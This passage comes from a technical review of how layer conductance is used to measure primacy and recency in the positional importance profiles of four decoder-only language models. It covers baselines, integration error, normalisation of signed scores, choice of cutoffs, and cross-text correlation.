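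The baseline can also be a real sentence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares "The parents" with "The parent" to study how a model chooses between "are" and "is". This works well for a question with two clear answers, but it is harder to find a sentence that represents having no information at any position. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes a proposal to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data.

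Some of the baseline problem cancels out in a position profile. Rahimi and colleagues average over the same words at every position, so a baseline that favours certain words affects all positions in much the same way. A baseline that favours certain positions is a more serious concern, because this averaging does not cancel its effect.

### The path from the baseline

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this problem. Liu and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a zero baseline to a sentence in which Llama-3.2 predicts the word "liberal", apparently because of the word "Columbia". The early words scored so high that they obscured "Columbia". Close to the baseline, at an $\alpha$ of about 0.01, the gradients were very large and fell roughly exponentially from the first position. They attribute this to attention sinks. These gradients dominated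 the integral, even though the model never receives inputs so close to the baseline in normal use.

Rescaling hidden states before attention probably contributes to the large gradients. Llama divides each hidden state by $\sqrt{\varepsilon + r^2}$, where $r$ is the root mean square of its entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If an embedding has $r = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, the rescaled embedding reaches half its final size at $\alpha = 0.018$ and almost 99% of it at $\alpha = 0.2$. Most of the change in what the first attention layer receives would then happen near the start of the line.

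If this distortion also affects layer conductance, it would make primacy look too strong and recency too weak in the lower layers. The top layer is fixed, so primacy would seem to fall with depth, and recency to rise, more steeply than they really do. The example does not prove that this happens, because Liu and colleagues scored each token by the length of its vector of integrated gradients, in which positive and negative entries cannot cancel. Layer conductance adds the entries with their signs, so some of the distortion may cancel out.

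Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two tasks. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the probability of the correct token fell. Integrated gradients did clearly worse than multiplying each input by its gradient in six of the twelve cases and about equally well in five. It did better only in translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it also beat every other method. This is a poor result for a method with a zero baseline, since a test that inserts zero vectors should suit it. However, Liu and colleagues used only 20 steps, so inaccurate integrals may explain part of the result.

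Defenders can also question such tests. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that the ranking of methods changes considerably with how researchers replace the tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2017. They could not tell whether a bad result came from the altered input, the model or the scoring method, so they justified integrated gradients by axioms such as completeness instead.

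The 2017 paper claimed that only methods based on paths from a baseline could satisfy a certain set of axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this is false for neural networks as stated, and repaired the result by adding another axiom. Even with that axiom, the choice of path is partly a matter of judgement. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Another method, Shapley-Shubik, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

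### Approximating the integral

Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. Captum uses 50 by default. In the two-position network, where each position should score 1.5 after the first layer, 50 equal steps give 1.53 if the program takes the gradient at the end of each step, as Shrikumar and colleagues do, and 1.47 if it takes the gradient at the start, as Captum does. The error can be much larger in a transformer, because its gradients may change sharply along the line.

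Arora and colleagues describe integrated gradients as noisy on deep models and requiring a lot of computation to be accurate. They used it to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. RelP, which simplifies the gradient calculation and needs only one pass, outperformed integrated gradients with ten passes in almost all settings. This is only indirect evidence about layer conductance, because they varied the activations instead of the input embeddings.

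Using more steps to approximate the integral does not always help. Shrikumar and colleagues used conductance to predict how the output of a digit-recognition network would change when they reset some of its neurons to their baseline values. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 with 10 steps and 255.7 with 100. Multiplying a single gradient by the change in activation did as well, with an error of 255.3. DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a baseline without computing an integral, had an error of 145.7.

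Completeness provides a partial check on the scores. Captum can compute the difference between their sum and the actual change in the logit, and a large difference means the calculation needs more steps. A small difference does not guarantee that each score is right, because errors at different positions can cancel out.

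## Position profiles and the primacy and recency fractions

Layer conductance gives one score for each hidden state in a window. The scores depend on the words in the window as well as their positions, so a single window is weak evidence about position. Rahimi and colleagues average the scores over hundreds of overlapping windows to get a position profile for each layer. The primacy and recency fractions summarise how much of the profile falls at the start and at the end.

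### From window scores to a profile

The first step is normalisation, which divides each token's score by the total for its window:

$$\tilde C_\ell(s) = \frac{C_\ell(s)}{\sum_{s'} C_\ell(s')}$$

By completeness, this total equals the full change in the logit, which is the same at every layer. A normalised score of 0.12 at a position means 12% of the change passes through the hidden state there. Normalisation also gives every window the same weight, whether its logit changed by 2 or by 20.

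The second step adds up the scores of the tokens that form each word. If a tokeniser splits "harbour" into two pieces with scores of 0.07 and 0.05, the word scores 0.12. Scoring whole words makes models with different tokenisers easier to compare and lets researchers group the scores by part of speech.

The windows are ten words long and advance through the text one word at a time. If they were three words long, "harbour" in "She left the harbour before the storm" would come third in "left the harbour", second in "the harbour before" and first in "harbour before the". "She" would only come first, and "storm" would only come last. Rahimi and colleagues drop words at the edges of a text that don't appear in every position. In this example, that leaves the first "the", "harbour" and "before", which each appear once in every position.

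A text of $N$ words contains $N-9$ ten-word windows, and $N-18$ of its words appear at all ten positions. Rahimi and colleagues used natural texts of 310 to 957 words, so between 292 and 939 words per text appear at all ten.

The last step averages over the $W$ remaining words. If $u_\ell(w,p)$ is the normalised score of word number $w$ when it stands at position $p$, the position profile of layer $\ell$ has the value

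$$m_\ell(p) = \frac{u_\ell(1,p) + u_\ell(2,p) + \cdots + u_\ell(W,p)}{W}$$

at that position.

The sliding window separates the effect of a position from the effect of the words that usually appear there. If researchers scored separate sentences, a high average at position 1 might come from words like "the", which often begin sentences but rarely end them. With a sliding window, the same words contribute to the average at every position.

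Sliding changes how each word relates to the word the model predicts. At position 10, "harbour" comes right before the predicted word, while at position 1 nine words separate them. Neighbouring words often constrain each other, as an article constrains the noun that follows it. Some of the recency in a profile may therefore come from the structure of language rather than from a preference built into the model.

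An average also hides how much the scores vary. A value of 0.12 at position 1 could mean that every word there scored about 0.12, or that 12% of the words scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Rahimi and colleagues map the variance separately. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) instead count how often each position has the highest score in its input. They trained classifiers on random sequences of punctuation with random labels, so no position could help with the task. In one model, plain gradients still gave the first position the highest score far more often than other positions, while the highest scores from integrated gradients were spread more evenly. Part of a position profile can therefore come from the scoring method.

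### The two fractions

Rahimi and colleagues define the primacy fraction as the share of a profile on the first 20% of positions and the recency fraction as the share on the last 20%:

$$\text{primacy fraction} = \frac{m_\ell(1) + \cdots + m_\ell(k)}{m_\ell(1) + \cdots + m_\ell(n)}, \qquad \text{recency fraction} = \frac{m_\ell(n-k+1) + \cdots + m_\ell(n)}{m_\ell(1) + \cdots + m_\ell(n)}$$

Here $n$ is the window length and $k$ is 20% of it. In a ten-word window $k$ is 2, so the primacy fraction covers positions 1 and 2, and the recency fraction covers positions 9 and 10. The denominator is close to 1 but not always exactly 1, because dropping the edge words leaves a slightly different set of windows to average at each position.

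Consider the following invented profile.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The values add up to 1. The primacy fraction is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, and the recency fraction is 0.14 + 0.25 = 0.39. If all ten positions were equally important, both fractions would be 0.20. The last two positions therefore have almost twice an even share, and the first two have slightly less than an even share.

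Yet position 1 is twice as important as each of the four positions after it. "Primacy" can mean a local peak like this one or an early share larger than an even spread would give. The example has only the local peak. Rahimi and colleagues describe both higher importance at the first or second position and early shares below 15% in most layers. These observations are compatible, but only the first is evidence of primacy.

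Other researchers compare the beginning of the input with the middle. Huan and Yuan divide each region's share of importance by the region's width to get a density, and define primacy as an early density higher than the middle density. Herasimchyk and colleagues use a similar comparison and also define "endpoint elevation", in which the first and last positions each have more importance than the average of the positions between them. The example passes both tests.

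| Test | Values in the example | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy fraction above an even share | 0.18 against 0.20 | No |
| Early density above middle density | 0.90 against 0.72 | Yes |
| Both end positions above the average of positions 2 to 9 | 0.12 and 0.25 against 0.08 | Yes |

The tests disagree because the shares must add up to 1, so strong recency lowers the primacy fraction. Suppose a higher layer halves the importance of positions 1 to 8 and moves the difference to positions 9 and 10. The primacy fraction falls from 0.18 to 0.09, although position 1 is still twice as important as position 2. Leaving out the last two positions avoids this effect. The first two positions then have 30% of the remaining importance in both layers, compared with an even share of 25%. A primacy fraction that falls with depth may therefore reflect only growing recency.

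Measures based on task accuracy do not have this constraint. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measure primacy as a model's accuracy when the relevant text comes first, minus its accuracy when that text is in the middle. They measure recency in the same way, with the relevant text at the end instead of the beginning. Accuracies of 90%, 60% and 80% at the beginning, middle and end would give a primacy of 0.3 and a recency of 0.2. Accuracy at the end could then rise to 100% without changing primacy. Rahimi and colleagues compare their results with those of Veseli and colleagues, but primacy can fall on one of these measures and stay the same on the other.

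An untrained transformer would also deviate from the even share of 0.20. With ten positions instead of three, the evenly averaging network from the earlier example has primacy and recency fractions of 0.22 and 0.36 two layers below the top, 0.10 and 0.60 one layer below it, and 0 and 1 at the top. Its recency fraction is well above 0.20 at all three layers, even though the network has learned nothing. An even spread is a useful reference for describing a profile, but researchers need to compare the model with an untrained one to find out what training has contributed.

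### Negative scores

The fractions are easiest to interpret when all the scores are positive, but layer conductance can also be negative. Suppose four positions have raw scores of 3, −2, −1 and 1. The scores add up to 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged and the first position has a "share" of 3, or 300%. This means that position 1 raised the logit by three times the net change and the other positions cancelled most of that increase, so the share can't be read as a proportion of a whole.

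Small totals cause a bigger problem. If the third score were −1.9, the total would be 0.1 and the normalised scores would be 30, −20, −19 and 10. In an average over 939 words, the value of 30 would add 0.03 to position 1. Logits have no natural zero point, so the change from the baseline can be small or negative when the model is confident in its prediction. Rahimi and colleagues divide by the plain sum and do not report how often negative scores or small totals occur.

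Researchers have handled signed scores in several ways. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The study used a model of images and text to predict where people look, and this method worked best among those tried. That supports using it to predict gaze, but does not show that negative scores are meaningless inside a model. *XU-RS* (2026), a method for explaining a language model's uncertainty, ranks tokens by non-negative magnitudes and keeps the signed scores for checking the total.

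| Treatment of 3, −2, −1 and 1 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Set negative scores to zero | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Use absolute values | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Both remedies produce proper shares, but the shares no longer divide up the change in the logit. Setting negative scores to zero shows which positions support the prediction, while taking absolute values shows which positions have a strong effect in either direction, including effects that cancel each other out.

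Another option is to average the windows first and normalise afterwards, as Herasimchyk and colleagues do. The order matters even more when scores can be negative, which theirs cannot. Suppose that a second window has raw scores of 1, 1, 2 and 6. Normalising each window first gives position 1 an average of (3 + 0.1)/2 = 1.55, while adding the windows first gives it 4/11, or about 0.36. The second method prevents a window with a tiny total from dominating the profile, but it gives more weight to windows in which the logit changes a lot.

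### The 20% cut and the window length

A transformer has no boundary at the first 20% of its input, so the cutoff is the analyst's choice. In the example profile, the early positions' share of importance can be above or below what an even spread would give, depending on the cutoff.

| Size of each end region | Even share | Primacy fraction | Recency fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
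| 20% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The model appears to favour the beginning with a 10% cut but neglect it with a 20% cut. Recency is well above the even share in all three rows. Huan and Yuan leave the width of the end regions adjustable. In one experiment, Herasimchyk and colleagues count the first and last 26 of 256 positions, about 10% at each end, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Rahimi and colleagues.

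The choice of cut has less effect on whether the fractions rise or fall with depth. Under the conditions of the earlier proof, the primacy fraction cannot rise from one layer to the next and the recency fraction cannot fall, wherever the cut lies.

A fixed percentage also covers more words in a longer window. The first 20% is 2 words out of 10 but 10 out of 50. Suppose the first word is twice as important as each of the others. The primacy fraction is then 3/11, or 0.27, with 10 words and 11/51, or 0.22, with 50. The fraction falls because the first 20% of the longer window includes eight more ordinary words, which dilute the effect of the first.

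Rahimi and colleagues repeated their analysis with 50-word windows on two stories and reported the same main patterns. They replaced Llama-3-8B with a smaller Llama model to save computation, so the two Llama analyses differ in model as well as window length. The full profiles are more informative than the fractions here because they show whether a peak still covers one or two words or has widened with the window.

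### A special start token

Some tokenisers put a special start token before the text. Llama-3's does this by default, but GPT-2's does not. Rahimi and colleagues do not state whether their windows included one. The first token often receives a lot of attention whatever it is, so a start token could strongly affect the measured primacy.

Suppose a start token has 30% of the importance at some layer and the ten words share the other 70% in the proportions of the example profile. If researchers count the start token as part of the first word, the primacy fraction is 0.43 and the recency fraction is 0.27. If they drop it and rescale the rest, the fractions return to 0.18 and 0.39. Kamp and colleagues dropped the special tokens after computing the scores. This limits the analysis to the text itself, but the remaining scores account for only part of the change in the output.

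The choice of baseline can also remove the start token from the profile. Under the causal mask, the hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token. If the baseline keeps the start token unchanged and sets only the word embeddings to zero, that hidden state stays constant along the path. The rate of change in the conductance formula is then zero, and so is the start token's score at every layer. If the baseline also sets the start token to zero, the start token can receive a large score. Two studies that use the same model, text and formula but different baselines could therefore report very different primacy.

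### Centre of mass and Wasserstein distance

The fractions ignore where importance falls within each region and how it is arranged in the middle 60%. The centre of mass uses every position. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, define it as the average distance from the most recent word, weighted by importance:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

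Here $a_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $d_i$ is its distance from the last word, which has distance 0. The centre of mass of the example profile is 3.5 words from the last word, compared with 4.5 if all positions counted equally, so importance lies on average one word closer to the end.

Two peaks at the ends can give the same centre of mass as one peak in the middle. A profile with half its importance at position 6 and half at position 7 also has a centre of mass of 3.5, although its primacy and recency fractions are both zero. Proietti and colleagues therefore add a measure of spread, the weighted standard deviation of the distances. It is 3.2 words in the example and 0.5 in the profile with two middle positions. In their data, a peak at the beginning barely moved the centre of mass but increased the spread.

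Negative scores can also put the centre of mass outside the input. For example, four words with scores 3, −2, −1 and 1 have a centre of mass 4 places before the last word, but the first word is only 3 places before it. The formula for spread requires non-negative scores.

Wasserstein distance compares two profiles. It is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work means the amount of importance moved multiplied by how far it moves. Herasimchyk and colleagues calculate it from running totals. If $F_p(k)$ is the share of profile $p$ on the first $k$ of $n$ positions, the normalised distance between $p$ and $q$ is

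$$W_1(p,q) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\big|F_p(k) - F_q(k)\big|$$

The Wasserstein distance reaches its maximum of 1 when one profile has everything at the first position and the other has everything at the last. It depends on the order of the positions, which is why *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare answers on a ten-point survey scale, where moving an answer by one point should count for less than moving it by nine. The Jensen-Shannon distance, which Kamp and colleagues use, compares profiles position by position and does not depend on how far apart the positions are. Suppose the example profile loses 0.05 at position 10 and gains it at either position 2 or position 5. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the same either way, because positions 2 and 5 start with equal values. The Wasserstein distance is 0.044 for the move to position 2 and 0.028 for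 the move to position 5.

Wasserstein distance is a poor test for a small bump at the beginning of a profile. In the example, evening out the first five positions to 0.072 each removes the bump, but this moves only a small amount of importance a short way, so the Wasserstein distance is small.

| Profile | Primacy fraction | Recency fraction | Centre of mass | Spread | Wasserstein distance from the example |
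|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.18 | 0.39 | 3.50 | 3.21 | 0 |
| Example without the bump | 0.14 | 0.39 | 3.38 | 3.05 | 0.013 |
| Half at position 6, half at position 7 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.267 |
| Even spread | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.50 | 2.87 | 0.116 |

The distance of 0.013 is small for the field. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured input influence in two different ways on the same models, and the resulting profiles differed by 0.06 on average. They also warn that profiles separated by a small distance can have different shapes, so a theory could predict a profile to within 0.06 and still be wrong about whether the first word stands out from its neighbours.

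## How the fractions change with depth in four models

Rahimi and colleagues computed the primacy and recency fractions at every layer of four decoder-only models, using ten-word windows and averaging over all their texts.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Position encoding | Training text | Importance of early positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 12 | Learned | Web pages | Bump at position 1 or 2 |
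| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 32 | Learned | The Pile, a mix of many datasets | Fraction above 0.25 in early layers, with an oscillation |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 32 | RoPE | Curated and synthetic text | Low fraction at all depths |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 32 | RoPE | Web text on a large scale | Fraction above 0.25 in early layers |

The paper describes all four models as using learned position embeddings, which is true only of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

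### From the first layer to the last

In the early layers, the recency fraction is about 0.3 to 0.4 in all four models, which is one and a half to two times an even share. It then rises steadily with depth and reaches almost 1 at the last layer. Rahimi and colleagues explain that late positions collect information from earlier ones, so deeper layers can rely on the late positions alone.

The primacy fraction peaks in the early layers and then settles at a lower level, below 0.15 in most layers. Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo have the highest peaks, above 0.25. At these peaks, if the recency fraction is at least 0.3, the six middle words together have at most 0.45 of the importance, compared with an even share of 0.60, so importance is concentrated at both ends. In Phi-2, the primacy fraction is low from the start. If a layer has a primacy fraction below 0.15 and a recency fraction of 0.35, the middle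 words have more than half of the importance.

The full profiles, unlike the fractions, show that in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama-3-8B the first or second position is more important than its neighbours through most of the network. The researchers connect this with attention sinks. In Phi-2 the difference appears only in the last few layers, which is odd because early positions have little importance left by then. At that depth, an early position matters only through the information that later positions still take from it, so the difference suggests that Phi-2's top layers draw more on the first word than on the words next to it.

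### Comparison with a network that has learned nothing

Some of these results would hold for any decoder-only model. The recency fraction must be 1 at the last layer, and we expect it to rise with depth because of the causal mask. The speed of the rise and the differences between models are more informative.

In the evenly averaging network from the earlier sections, with ten positions and each layer replacing half of every hidden state with an average, the recency fraction is 0.21 three layers below the top and 0.07 five layers below it. The trained models still have recency fractions of 0.3 to 0.4 near the bottom, which is 11 layers below the top in GPT-2 and 31 in the others, so importance must move much more slowly from layer to layer in these models.

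Replacing a smaller share of each hidden state gives a closer match. Suppose each layer of a 32-layer network keeps 96% of every hidden state and replaces the other 4% with the unweighted average of the hidden states at all positions up to and including its own.

| After layer | Recency fraction | Primacy fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 1 | 0 |

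With a share of 4%, the recency fraction in the first layer matches the measurements. Without further adjustment, the primacy fraction is then above 0.25 at the bottom and below 0.15 in the upper half, much as in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo. This network has no learned weights, position encoding or attention sinks, so the broad trends in both fractions, including a fairly high primacy fraction near the bottom, are weak evidence of what a model has learned.

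Many attention patterns could produce the same two fractions, so the match does not show that Llama-3-8B spreads its attention evenly. The match also depends on the mixing weights. Huan and Yuan stress that neither the causal mask nor the residual connections force a U-shaped profile on their own.

A 12-layer network of this kind has to replace 11% in each layer, instead of 4%, to start from the same recency fraction of 0.36. GPT-2 starts in the same range as the deeper models, so it probably moves more importance per layer than they do. Its rise would look steep if the fractions were plotted against layer number, but plotting them against relative depth would hide this difference.

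Phi-2 differs most from the evenly averaging network. Its primacy fraction is low in the early layers, where the averaging network's is highest. Attention to nearby words could produce this. If position 10 attends mostly to positions 8 and 9, and those attend mostly to positions 6 and 7, the middle words gain importance in the lower layers before the first two words do. This explanation would fit the fractions, but they are not enough to confirm it.

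### The meeting point near position 6

Rahimi and colleagues also observed that the profiles of different models and layers are almost identical near position 6, especially in the intermediate layers. They suggest that the middle of the window is less sensitive to differences in architecture.

A simpler explanation is that every profile adds up to 1, so a profile that is higher than another at the end must be lower somewhere else, and the two must cross. For example, suppose two straight-line profiles over ten positions rise by 0.01 and 0.02 per position. Their recency fractions are 0.28 and 0.36. Their values are 0.055 and 0.010 at position 1, more than a fivefold difference, but 0.105 and 0.110 at position 6. All straight-line profiles over ten positions with a total of 1 meet halfway between positions 5 and 6, whatever their slope.

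Real profiles are curved, so their crossing points can shift and need not coincide exactly. Still, profiles that differ mainly in how strongly they are skewed towards the end should roughly converge near the middle. This convergence can't continue to the top of the network, where the importance of position 6 falls to zero.

### Windows of fifty words

The researchers repeated the analysis with 50-word windows to check whether the results depend on window length. They used two transcribed spoken stories, *Pie Man* (957 words) and *Shapes* (910 words), and a scrambled version of *Pie Man*. In the two stories, 859 and 812 words respectively appear at all fifty window positions, so the averages still include hundreds of words.

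The main trends were the same. The recency fraction rose with depth, and the primacy fraction was weak and declined.

This is evidence that the trends are not limited to ten-word inputs, but the differences between models are less certain. The Llama model in this analysis was Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, so nobody has checked whether the high early primacy of Llama-3-8B also occurs in longer windows. The paper's summary of the replicated findings does not mention GPT-Neo's oscillation.

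The longer windows could also test whether the curves converge because the total is fixed. If so, the meeting point should move towards the middle of the longer window, to between positions 25 and 26 for straight-line profiles. If something about the sixth word were responsible, the curves would still meet there. The paper does not report where they meet in the longer windows.

### GPT-Neo's early oscillation

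GPT-Neo's primacy fraction oscillates in the early layers rather than falling smoothly. Rahimi and colleagues note that this fits the model's design, which alternates between global and local attention layers. Each position can attend to all earlier positions in a global layer, but only to the most recent ones in a local layer.

The obvious version of this explanation fails because the local layers could reach every earlier token in these experiments, just like the global ones. The local layers cover 256 tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT Neo*. A ten-word window is far shorter than that, and a 50-word window would exceed it only if the words averaged more than five tokens each.

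Training on longer texts may still have led local and global layers to attend differently. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the longest the model accepts, the last 1,792 positions cannot attend to the first token in a local layer, but every position can in a global layer. Global layers may therefore have learned to rely on the first token more, and may do so even in short windows.

But different attention patterns are not enough to produce an oscillation. Under the conditions of the earlier proof about the causal mask, the primacy fraction cannot rise from one layer to the next, whatever the attention pattern. Layers that attend to distant words and layers that attend to nearby words would only make it fall by different amounts. An oscillation includes at least one rise, so the proof's conditions must not all hold. Possible reasons are negative contributions, changes in attention that the fixed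 mixing weights leave out, and errors in the estimated scores.

Another result in the paper suggests that negative scores are common. Rahimi and colleagues report that, at every position, early layers have the highest score for the largest share of words. The word at position 10 always has a normalised score of 1 at the last layer, so many words at that position must score above 1 in an early layer. This is possible only if the scores at the other positions add up to a negative number, which means that the fractions in the early layers are not strictly shares.

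A measurement error is harder to rule out. Proietti and colleagues found a different oscillation in Llama-3.2-1B, where importance rose and fell from one input position to another. It appeared with integrated gradients and gradient times input, but not with SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over several slightly noisy copies of the input. It was also absent with shorter contexts, with another set of stories and in Qwen2-1.5B, a model of similar design. They concluded that it was not a stable feature of the architecture.

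GPT-Neo's oscillation across layers appears in results averaged over many windows and several texts, so noise that depends on a particular text should mostly cancel out. An error that recurs in every window, such as one from the zero baseline or from too few integration steps, would remain. Repeating the analysis with other baselines and more steps would help to detect such an error. A direct test of the architectural explanation would compare two models trained on the same text, one with alternating local and global layers and one with only global layers. The researchers did neither, so for now the explanation rests on the resemblance between the curve and the alternating layers.

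### Phi-2's low primacy

In the first version of their paper, Rahimi and colleagues suggested that Phi-2's low primacy may come from its curated training data. They did not test this, and comparing the four models cannot confirm it or rule it out, because the models differ in several ways at once. GPT-Neo is the closest match for Phi-2, with the same number of parameters and layers, but it has a different position encoding, different training text and local attention layers.

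The type of position encoding cannot explain the differences by itself. Llama-3-8B uses RoPE, as Phi-2 does, but still has a high primacy fraction in its early layers, and GPT-Neo reaches a similar level with learned position embeddings. A start token might contribute to the result for Llama-3-8B, but probably not for GPT-Neo, which uses GPT-2's tokeniser.

Experiments on other kinds of model show that training data can matter. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) tested eight dense retrievers of different designs. Dense retrievers turn a text into a single vector so that a search engine can compare it with a query. The researchers controlled the position of the relevant text in the training data and found that the data determined which part of a text the retrievers favoured. This is strong evidence for retrievers because the researchers changed the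 data directly. However, next-word prediction is a different task, and ordinary training text has no single relevant passage to position.

Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, found no such effect in Mamba, the state-space model. They compared two 2.8-billion-parameter versions, one trained on the Pile and the other on SlimPajama. Each version answered questions from ten documents, only one of which contained the answer, and they moved that document through all ten positions. The training text changed overall accuracy, but the advantage of the first position over the middle differed between the two versions by only 0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.030 to 0.016).

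This is only weak evidence against the explanation for Phi-2. The version of Mamba trained on the Pile had a primacy of −0.001 in the main experiment, so training on other data had no primacy advantage to remove. In addition, the measure was accuracy, which can change independently of slot importance.

In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained models to recall lists and found that recency matched how often the task required recent items, while primacy seemed to depend more on the model's design. A recurrent network that processes items in order recalled the beginning of a list almost perfectly and usually began its recall with the first item. T5, a transformer that reads its input in both directions, showed no primacy after training on the same task. But all four models in the study by Rahimi and colleagues process text in one direction, so reading direction cannot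 explain why Phi-2 has less primacy than the others.

The training data explanation for Phi-2 is still a guess, because no one appears to have trained its architecture on ordinary web text and computed its profiles again. If doing so raised the primacy fraction, the training data would be a good explanation.

### Newer models and longer inputs

The four models date from 2019 to 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. No study seems to have repeated the full layer-by-layer analysis on newer or larger models. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) came closest in *KVComm*, a study of how language models can exchange information without writing text. They removed or kept the hidden states of particular tokens at a given layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in its performance on social science questions. The last token's hidden state mattered most, especially in later layers.

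This supports the direction of the recency trend with a method that does not use gradients or a baseline. It provides no evidence about the size of the fractions, and the direction was the most predictable part of the original result. Llama-3.1-8B is also closely related to Llama-3-8B, so the finding extends the range of models only a little.

Studies of input influence cover more recent models. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured it in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, and Proietti and colleagues in several models including Gemma and Falcon3. Both often found that influence peaked at the two ends of the input. Input influence equals slot importance only before the first layer, so these results can support a U-shaped profile there but not a particular change with depth. Their inputs were also much longer, with 256 tokens or more in the main experiments.

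The ten-word and 50-word windows were too short to show a further difference between architectures. Every window fitted within GPT-Neo's local range of 256 tokens, so all layers in the study had access to the whole input. In a longer input, a local layer can move information forward by at most 255 positions. Information from the first word of a 2,000-token text could reach the last position only through several local layers or through a global one. The primacy fraction might then fall in distinct steps at the global layers.

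## Stability across texts and differences between word types

The fractions in the previous section are averages over all the texts, so they hide any differences between one text and another. Rahimi and colleagues also compared the texts and concluded that the profiles belong to the model and not to what it reads. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The inputs differ in content. They are two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles (*Alabama*, *Albedo* and *Anarchism*), three scientific texts, and a copy of the story *Pie Man* with its words in random order.
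2. At every layer of every model, the profiles from these inputs have an average correlation above 0.99.
3. If the profiles came from the meaning of the texts or the order of the words, they would differ between inputs.
4. The profiles therefore come from the model.

The first version of the paper described the profiles as architectural. The revised version uses the term "model-internal", although one figure caption still mentions an "architectural origin". The newer term is more accurate because a trained model consists of an architecture and weights learned from data, and comparing texts cannot separate the effects of the two.

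The variety of inputs is also limited. The eight natural texts total about 5,900 words of English prose and include no computer code or other languages.

### What a correlation above 0.99 can miss

A correlation between two importance profiles depends mostly on the positions whose importance is furthest from the average, which in the upper layers means the last position.

| | Position 1 | Positions 2 to 9, each | Position 10 |
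|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 0.06 | 0.0175 | 0.80 |
| Profile B | 0.01 | 0.02375 | 0.80 |

A and B correlate at 0.997, although the first position is six times as important in A as in B. That position is also more important than its neighbours in A but less important than them in B. When position 10 is excluded, the correlation is −1. In the last layer, position 10 always has all the importance, so any two texts must correlate at exactly 1.

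The correlation is more informative in the lower layers, where the final peak is smaller. The example profile used earlier to explain the fractions has 0.12 at position 1, 0.06 at each of the next four positions and 0.25 at position 10. Evening out the first five positions lowers the correlation with the original to 0.95. Removing only half of the bump, so that position 1 falls to 0.096, still lowers it to 0.989. A correlation above 0.99 is therefore good evidence that an early bump in the lower layers has a similar size in different texts.

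But correlation does not measure how pronounced a profile is. If one text had the example profile and another had an equal mix of that profile and an even spread, their recency fractions would be 0.39 and 0.295, but the correlation would still be exactly 1. Reporting the two fractions for each text would show this difference.

Averaging over pairs can also hide an exception. Nine inputs form 36 pairs, eight of which include the shuffled story. If the shuffled story correlated at only 0.96 with each of the others, and the others matched one another perfectly, the average would still be 0.991. The separate plots for the shuffled story partly address this concern because they have similar peaks at both ends.

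To show that a profile is specific to one model, we would also need to know how strongly the profiles of different models correlate on the same text. All four models' profiles peak at the last position, so they could also correlate above 0.99 with one another.

### What averaging removes

Some of the agreement between texts comes from the design of the study. Each profile averages the same words at every position, which removes much of what a text could change. Suppose the score of word $w$ at position $p$ is

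$$u_\ell(w,p) = m_\ell(p) + a_\ell(w) + r_\ell(w,p)$$

where $m_\ell(p)$ depends only on the position, $a_\ell(w)$ depends only on the word, and $r_\ell(w,p)$ is whatever is particular to that word at that position. A word that matters a lot wherever it stands has a high $a_\ell(w)$, which raises all ten positions by the same amount and leaves the shape of the profile unchanged. Only $r_\ell(w,p)$ can make the shapes differ between texts, and its effects mostly cancel out over hundreds of words unless many of them lean the same way.

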